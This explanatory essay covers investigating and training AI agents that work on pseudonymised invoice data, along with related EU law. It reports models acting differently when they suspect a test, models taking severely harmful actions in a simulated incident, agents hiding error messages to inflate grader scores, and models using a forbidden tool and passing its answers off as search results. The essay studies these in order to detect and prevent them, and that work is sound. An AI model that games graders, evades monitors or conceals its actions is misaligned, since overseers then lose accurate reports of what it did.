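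The agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, though this doesn't show that they act on the difference. Telling a model that it is in real use may not help much. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested.

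Anthropic ran into the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested newer models on it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from the result about real situations.

Suppose the agent in the invented example has a wrong aim, suspects a test in half of its replays, and holds the invoice whenever it does. It would then pay again in 45% of replays instead of 90%. If it paid again in all five of five replays, the odds between bad reasoning and a wrong aim would be almost even. Paying again in only two of five would be more misleading, because an investigator who still expected 90% would calculate odds of 343 to 1 in favour of bad reasoning, when the correct figure is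 about 8 to 1. The error can also go the other way, because an agent that thinks nothing is at stake may pay more readily than it would with real money.

Replaying real records reduces this problem. In Williams and colleagues' study, models suspected a test about as often in replays of real conversations as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The company should therefore use the actual invoice and its history, and keep the repair as small as possible.

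### Records to keep

The essay on warning shots gives the minimum for a replay as the full message history and a copy of the files at the time. If the agent used live outside services, another model may have to simulate their replies. An agent that works on altered data needs some further records:

| Record | Why the investigation needs it |
|---|---|
| The view as delivered, including images and tool results | The transform may not produce the same view again |
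| The transform's version and settings | Staff can reproduce the fault and look for other payments it affected |
| The mapping table as it stood at the time | A later invoice may have changed the value behind a placeholder |
| The model's version and sampling settings | Another version, or more random sampling, may lead to a different decision |
| Any summary that replaced earlier context, with the text it replaced | The summary may have left out or changed the deciding fact |
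| The state of files, accounts and random numbers | The replay may otherwise differ from the real run |

When an agent's history gets too long, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. This summary is another transform that can merge and split things, and it is easy to overlook. Anthropic paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. After the first summary, the model almost never said yes. After the second, it said yes about 40% of the time.

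Even complete records don't guarantee an exact replay. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reports that earlier work on investigating agents found that the randomness in a model's decisions fundamentally limits reconstruction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be impossible with a model on somebody else's servers. In that case, the company has to rely on how often the agent repeats its decision.

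Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, explain why records of the model alone would not be enough to account for an agent's actions. They treat an agent as a combination of a model, the software around it, its environment and the person or organisation that gives it authority. The software includes whatever builds the model's context, so changing that software can change the result even if the model stays the same.

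### The privacy cost and the mapping table

Anyone who breaks into a store containing the agent's views, the originals and the mapping table gets everything the transform was supposed to hide. The company can reduce this risk by leaving the originals in the accounting system and recording only a reference to each one. If the transform always gives the same output for the same input, the company can store a digital fingerprint of the view instead of the view itself, then rebuild the view when needed and check that the fingerprint matches. This saves space and exposes less, but it fails if the old software or any of the inputs are no longer available.

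How long to keep the records is harder to decide. A supplier may not mention a duplicate payment for months, so deleting views after a few weeks could make the cause impossible to find. A reasonable compromise is to keep every view for as long as duplicates usually take to surface, then keep only those from wrong payments and a random sample of correct ones. Reviewers need the correct ones to judge whether a fault in the view is more common when the agent goes wrong.

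The mapping table needs the most protection, because anyone who has it can turn every stored placeholder back into a real value. It is safest with a team that doesn't run the agent or review its payments, such as the company's security staff. That team can answer many questions without releasing any real values. In the Marsh Lane case, an investigator can confirm the split just by asking whether INVOICE-7 and INVOICE-12 stand for the same invoice. If the investigator needs a real account number, the team can release that one entry and record who asked for it and why.

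The repaired view contains only placeholders, so the company can send it to the outside model that made the decision while revealing almost nothing new. This is another reason to try it before the original. A small company without a separate team can still store the table under a different login from the agent's records and log every use.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would usually not count as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Act doesn't explicitly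 require most of these logs to show exactly what the agent saw.

Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

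The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable living people, so it covers a self-employed printer's bank account but generally not a large company's. Under the GDPR, data is pseudonymised if nobody can link it to a particular person without additional information, such as the mapping table, which the holder must keep separately and protect. For a company that holds the table, placeholders for people are still personal data, so the GDPR's limits on how much data to store and for how long apply to the agent's views as well as the originals.

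In EDPS v SRB, decided on September 4, 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered a case where the recipient had no such table. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. The comments carried codes that only the Board could link to names. The Court ruled that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the people.

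The Court also ruled that the duty to tell people which recipients will get their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The duty can therefore apply even if the recipient can't identify anyone. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data as the GDPR does.

An outside model provider that receives only placeholders may therefore hold no personal data under these rules. But the company can't assume this, because people may still be identifiable from text without names, as Lermen and colleagues' test on forum users showed. If the company gives the provider the mapping table to help with an investigation, the provider can identify people directly, and the data becomes personal data for the provider too.

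## Training an agent on feedback from people who see other data

Once a company knows why its agent pays duplicates, it may want to train the agent to stop. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score examples of the agent's work, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the agent to earn higher predicted scores. If the graders see less than the agent does, the agent can learn to make its work look good to them instead of doing it well. Graders who see more than the agent grade it on distinctions it can't make without the data it's missing.

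### Graders who see less than the agent

An agent that installs software sees every error message, while a grader may see only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches in this situation. The grader doesn't know exactly what happened, so they average over the possibilities. Let G(s) be the true value of a run s, and let o be what the grader sees of it. The run then looks as if it is worth

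L(s) = Σₜ B(t | o) × G(t)

where B(t | o) is the probability the grader gives to run t after seeing o. When two runs s and s′ are compared, the grader prefers s with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [L(s) − L(s′)]))

where a larger β means the grader picks the better-looking run more reliably. Ordinary RLHF assumes that these choices reflect G. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns L instead, and training favours whatever looks best on average.

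Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, each by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

- In deceptive inflation, the agent's work looks better than the best behaviour would, and the grader overestimates it by more.
- In overjustification, the agent's work is truly worse than the best behaviour, and the grader underestimates it by less. The agent has paid too much to make a good impression.

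They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week to talk to an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

One of their examples shows how deceptive inflation arises. An agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and may now try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The installation works half the time. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run a command that hides error messages, in which case failure subtracts 6, because the grader dislikes hidden failures even more. If the log shows only the driver, the grader thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5), and so values the log at the average, −2.

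| | Stop after the driver | Try CUDA, normal log | Try CUDA, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| How it looks to the grader | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

An open failure totals −4, while a hidden one appears to total −2, so the agent gets a higher score for worse work by hiding its errors. With these values, hiding errors stops raising the score only if the grader believes that more than five in six such logs conceal a failure.

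Suspicious graders can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. If the grader is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, it will value stopping at −4.4. It will value an open attempt to install CUDA at −2.5, its true value. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

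Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF in this setting selects a behaviour that is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour is not among those RLHF rates highest, then the selected behaviour shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. How good a behaviour looks equals its true value plus any overestimate and minus any underestimate. The selected behaviour looks better than the best one but is worse, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

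The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, that the same run always looks the same to the grader, and that the grader chooses according to the formula above. The result also depends on the grader not knowing how the agent behaves. A grader who reasoned ideally and knew exactly how often the agent hides errors would be right on average, and the problem would disappear.

### Working out what the grader believed

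If the developer knows what graders believe when they see a given log, it can treat their feedback as a judgement of what they thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated installation cases where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour. Accounting for the grader's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of them, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It didn't in the fourth, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no comparison could show whether the grader would approve of suppressing them. The grader was also a program whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly, which wouldn't be possible with a person.

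Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the idea more realistic. They doubt that people assign probabilities to entire runs, so they assume that people judge a few features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Ordinary training rewards the robot for holding its hand in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could use their approval to reward grasping the ball instead.

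The same method could work for payments. Suppose a grader who sees only the word "paid" thinks there is a 90% chance that the money reached the right account, and gives a score of 7. Many combinations of values fit this score, such as 10 for a correct payment and −20 for a wrong one, or 0 for a correct payment and 70 for a wrong one. If the grader also scores an obviously wrong payment at −20, a correct payment must be worth 10. The reward model can then give −20 to a wrong payment that the grader would have scored at 7 because the error was hidden.

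This works only if the grader sometimes recognises the fault, because a fault that no grader ever notices doesn't affect the scores. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the developer can recover the true values if the beliefs graders form across all the material they see can be combined to reproduce every possible mixture of features.

Lang and Forré also propose changing how the reward model is trained. If the grader's view lacks some information, they would train the reward model on only that view and the grader's scores, then give it the full record when it scores the agent. A reward model trained on full records may learn to reward errors hidden from the grader, because those errors can appear alongside high scores. A grader who sees everything but misunderstands it is harder to handle. For that case, they suggest prompting the reward model to interpret the record as a typical evaluator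 would, or using an earlier, less capable version of it, but they call this part of their proposal speculative. They ran no experiments, so it remains unclear whether a reward model trained on partial views would judge full records well.

### Tests with language models

The problem appears in trained language models. Lang and Forré cite two experiments from 2024. Denison and colleagues found that a model altered a file to make a simulated evaluator believe the model had completed a checklist. Wen and colleagues found that trained models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check answers and programs properly.

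*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that trained three small models to answer questions by searching. The models could also use a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. One training method rewarded only task success. Another added a monitor that read the full record of each run and learned alongside the agent.

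| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the forbidden tool, before training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Used it, rewarded for success alone | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Used it, with the trained monitor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Succeeded without it, before training | 15.8% | 27.6% | 33.2% |
| Succeeded without it, rewarded for success alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Succeeded without it, with the trained monitor | 38.2% | 46.8% | 47.4% |

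After training on success alone, the models also presented the forbidden answers as ordinary search results in 5% to 15% of cases. A grader who saw only the final answers would have concluded that training had gone very well.

The monitor has to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it, then explain how they are connected. Software checks that the quoted passages appear in the record, and a separate model judges whether they support the accusation. The penalty for a confirmed accusation is larger than anything the agent could gain by cheating. Without the check on quotations, the judging model approved about half of the monitor's faulty reports, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time.

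Monitors that did not learn during training worked less well because agents often found ways to evade them. A small monitor was enough if it kept learning. Qwen2.5-3B also reduced the larger Qwen3-8B's use of the forbidden tool to 0.0%.

These results come from small models and a shortcut the researchers had planted. Rewarding apparent success doesn't always make deception more common. In a role-playing test where agents could hide a mistake or a bad motive, this training reduced Qwen3-8B's deception rate from 69.0% to 30.9%. The trained monitor reduced it to 7.2%.

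### Graders who see more than the agent

When graders work from the originals and the agent sees placeholders, the agent has no way to hide the forged invoice, but it can't learn to recognise it either. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, and let R(s, a) be the score for action a when the true situation is s. From the agent's side, the reward for that action is

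R(h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h) × R(s, a)

This definition comes from *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021). It averages over every situation consistent with the same history, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose 2% of invoices with matching placeholders are forged. Graders give 1 for paying a genuine invoice, −20 for paying a forged one and 0 for holding. The average score for paying is

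0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = 0.58

so the agent learns to pay. That is the best policy for its view, just as holding every invoice was when a split hid the duplicates. Harsher or more careful grading can change the average, and so make the agent hold everything, but it can't teach the agent which invoices are forged.

The agent gets 1 for some payments and −20 for others that look the same to it. It can't see what the graders see, so the difference is noise to it, which matters when there are few examples. A batch of 100 such invoices has about a 13% chance of containing no forgeries, in which case the agent would learn that paying is always safe. The batch has about a 5% chance of containing five or more, which is enough to make holding look better.

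The agent may also learn to rely on a proxy, a visible detail that is correlated with the hidden one. If 8% of evening invoices and 1% of other invoices are forged, the average reward for paying is −0.68 for evening invoices and 0.79 for the others, so the agent will learn to hold evening invoices. This helps while the pattern lasts, but fraudsters can start sending their invoices in the morning, and honest suppliers who send theirs in the evening get paid late.

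If the graders can see an applicant's gender and favour men, an agent that cannot see it may still learn to reproduce their preference from proxies for gender that the transform left in. Hiding a fact from the agent for fairness therefore requires hiding it from the graders too, though an auditor still needs it to check for bias.

### Copying people who knew more

Companies also train agents on examples of good work by experts. This can teach an agent to state things it has no way of knowing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert was told.

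In those records, opening box 1 is always followed by a prize, and so is opening box 2. The model correctly learns that

P(prize | the expert opens a box) = 1

Now the model has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain of winning, whichever box it picked. The correct calculation is

P(prize | the model opens a box) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

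The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew the location, but the model doesn't know it, so the model's own choice is not evidence. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. Their remedy is for the model to treat its actions as interventions, which are not evidence about earlier facts. The model can then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. They show that suitable training signals can teach a model this distinction. The problem also disappears if the model can see what the expert saw.

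Suppose staff with the originals process 1,000 invoices whose placeholders match, 20 of which are forged. On those 20 they write "The account number differs from our records" and hold the payment. An agent trained to imitate them can't tell which 20 they chose. If it writes the sentence as often as they do, it picks about 20 invoices at random, and on average fewer than one of those is forged. If it always gives the most likely response, it never writes the sentence and pays all 20 forged invoices.

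The random version can do further damage. The sentence was true every time it appeared in the examples, so the agent will treat it as fact in whatever it writes next, and might accuse an honest supplier of fraud. A reviewer could easily mistake this for carelessness or lying, although the agent is doing what its examples taught it.

### Critics that see the original

Many training methods use an extra model called a critic, which estimates how well the agent is likely to do from a given point. If the results are better than the critic's estimate, training makes the agent's action more likely. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so developers often let the critic see the true situation even though the agent can't.

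Baisero and Amato show that this can mislead training if the critic sees nothing else. In one of their test tasks, one path at a fork leads to heaven and the other to hell, and a priest elsewhere can tell the agent which is which. Say heaven is worth 1 and hell −1. An agent that has visited the priest can expect 1 at the fork, while one that has to guess can expect 0.

The true situation includes where the agent and heaven are, but not whether the agent has asked the priest. A critic that sees only the true situation therefore has to give the same value to agents that have asked and agents that haven't, for example 0.5 if half of the agents that reach the fork have visited the priest. Asking then seems to gain nothing, so the agent may never learn to do it. A critic that also sees the agent's history can give a value of 1 to agents that have asked and 0 to those that haven't.

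An agent that can request a full comparison of account numbers before paying is in the same position. If the critic sees the invoice and the accounts but not whether the agent requested the comparison, it can't give the agent credit for checking.

Baisero and Amato prove that a critic with both kinds of information is right on average for any task and any way of choosing actions:

V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × V(h, s)

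V(h) is the value the agent can expect given its history h, and V(h, s) is the value it can expect given both h and the true situation s. The estimates of a critic given only s are not guaranteed to match V(h) on average. If the agent has a memory, the value this critic is meant to estimate is generally not well defined, because the agent's next action depends on history that s leaves out. These problems don't arise if each observation corresponds to exactly one situation and the agent responds only to its latest observation, but then nothing is really hidden from the agent.

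The critic given only the true situation was competitive on one of the eight navigation tasks. On the other seven, it failed, learned a worse solution or became unstable. The critic given both did about as well as the best alternative or better on all eight, and was the only one to solve either version of the heaven and hell task.

The critic may not need the whole history. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove that the same guarantee holds when the critic sees the true situation and the agent's memory, which is the summary the agent uses to choose its actions. Seeing the memory alone is not enough, because different situations can leave the agent with the same memory.

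They tested this with a simulated drone that uses a camera to chase another drone. In an open arena, where little is hidden, a critic given only the true situation did about as well as their critic. In an arena with a wall that could hide the other drone, their critic did slightly better. The danger therefore seems to depend on how much the agent has to find out and remember.

All these proofs concern exact values, which a real critic only approximates. Even with a perfect critic, the agent learns only the average over invoices that look the same to it, though it may learn that average faster.

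### Choosing and checking the views

The following choices avoid most of these problems:

| Part of training | What it should see | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grader judging results | The original and a full record of the agent's actions | Hidden errors then lower the score |
| Grader judging the agent's reasoning | The agent's view, before the original | The agent isn't penalised for facts it didn't have |
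| Person writing examples | The agent's view and tools | The examples contain only what the agent could know |
| Reward model, learning from scores | What the grader saw | It learns what the grader was judging |
| Reward model, scoring the agent | The full record, after tests on cases with known answers | Faults the grader would miss can count |
| Critic | The original and the agent's history or memory | The agent gets credit for finding things out |
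| Agent | The view it will have in use | It doesn't learn to rely on facts it will lose |

Full records take a long time to read. Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements based on the full record with quicker ones based on part of it. The full-record judgements can also show whether training is going wrong.

| Failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Grade a random sample again from full records | Ordinary scores rise while full-record scores stall or fall |
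| Overjustification | Do the same, and count the cost of extra steps and reading time | Reports get longer while full-record scores fall |
| Grades that act as noise | Group runs with the same view and the same action | Scores differ widely within a group |
| Reliance on a proxy | Change one detail that shouldn't matter and run the agent again | The decision changes |
| Claims the agent can't support | Give a checker only the agent's view and each claim | The checker can't find a basis for the claim |
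| A misleading critic | Compare its estimates with results when the agent did and didn't gather information | The results differ but the estimates don't |

In the installation example, as the agent learned to hide errors, the ordinary score would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 and the score from full records would fall from 3.5 to 3. A company that tracked only the ordinary score would think the agent was improving.

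Grades within a group can also differ widely because the graders disagree with each other, so two of them should score the same originals before anyone attributes the differences to the transform. If they agree, the agent lacks a fact that the graders are using, and more grading won't supply it. The company has to repair the transform or let the agent request the missing comparison, and then collect new grades, because the old ones reflect decisions the agent made without that fact.
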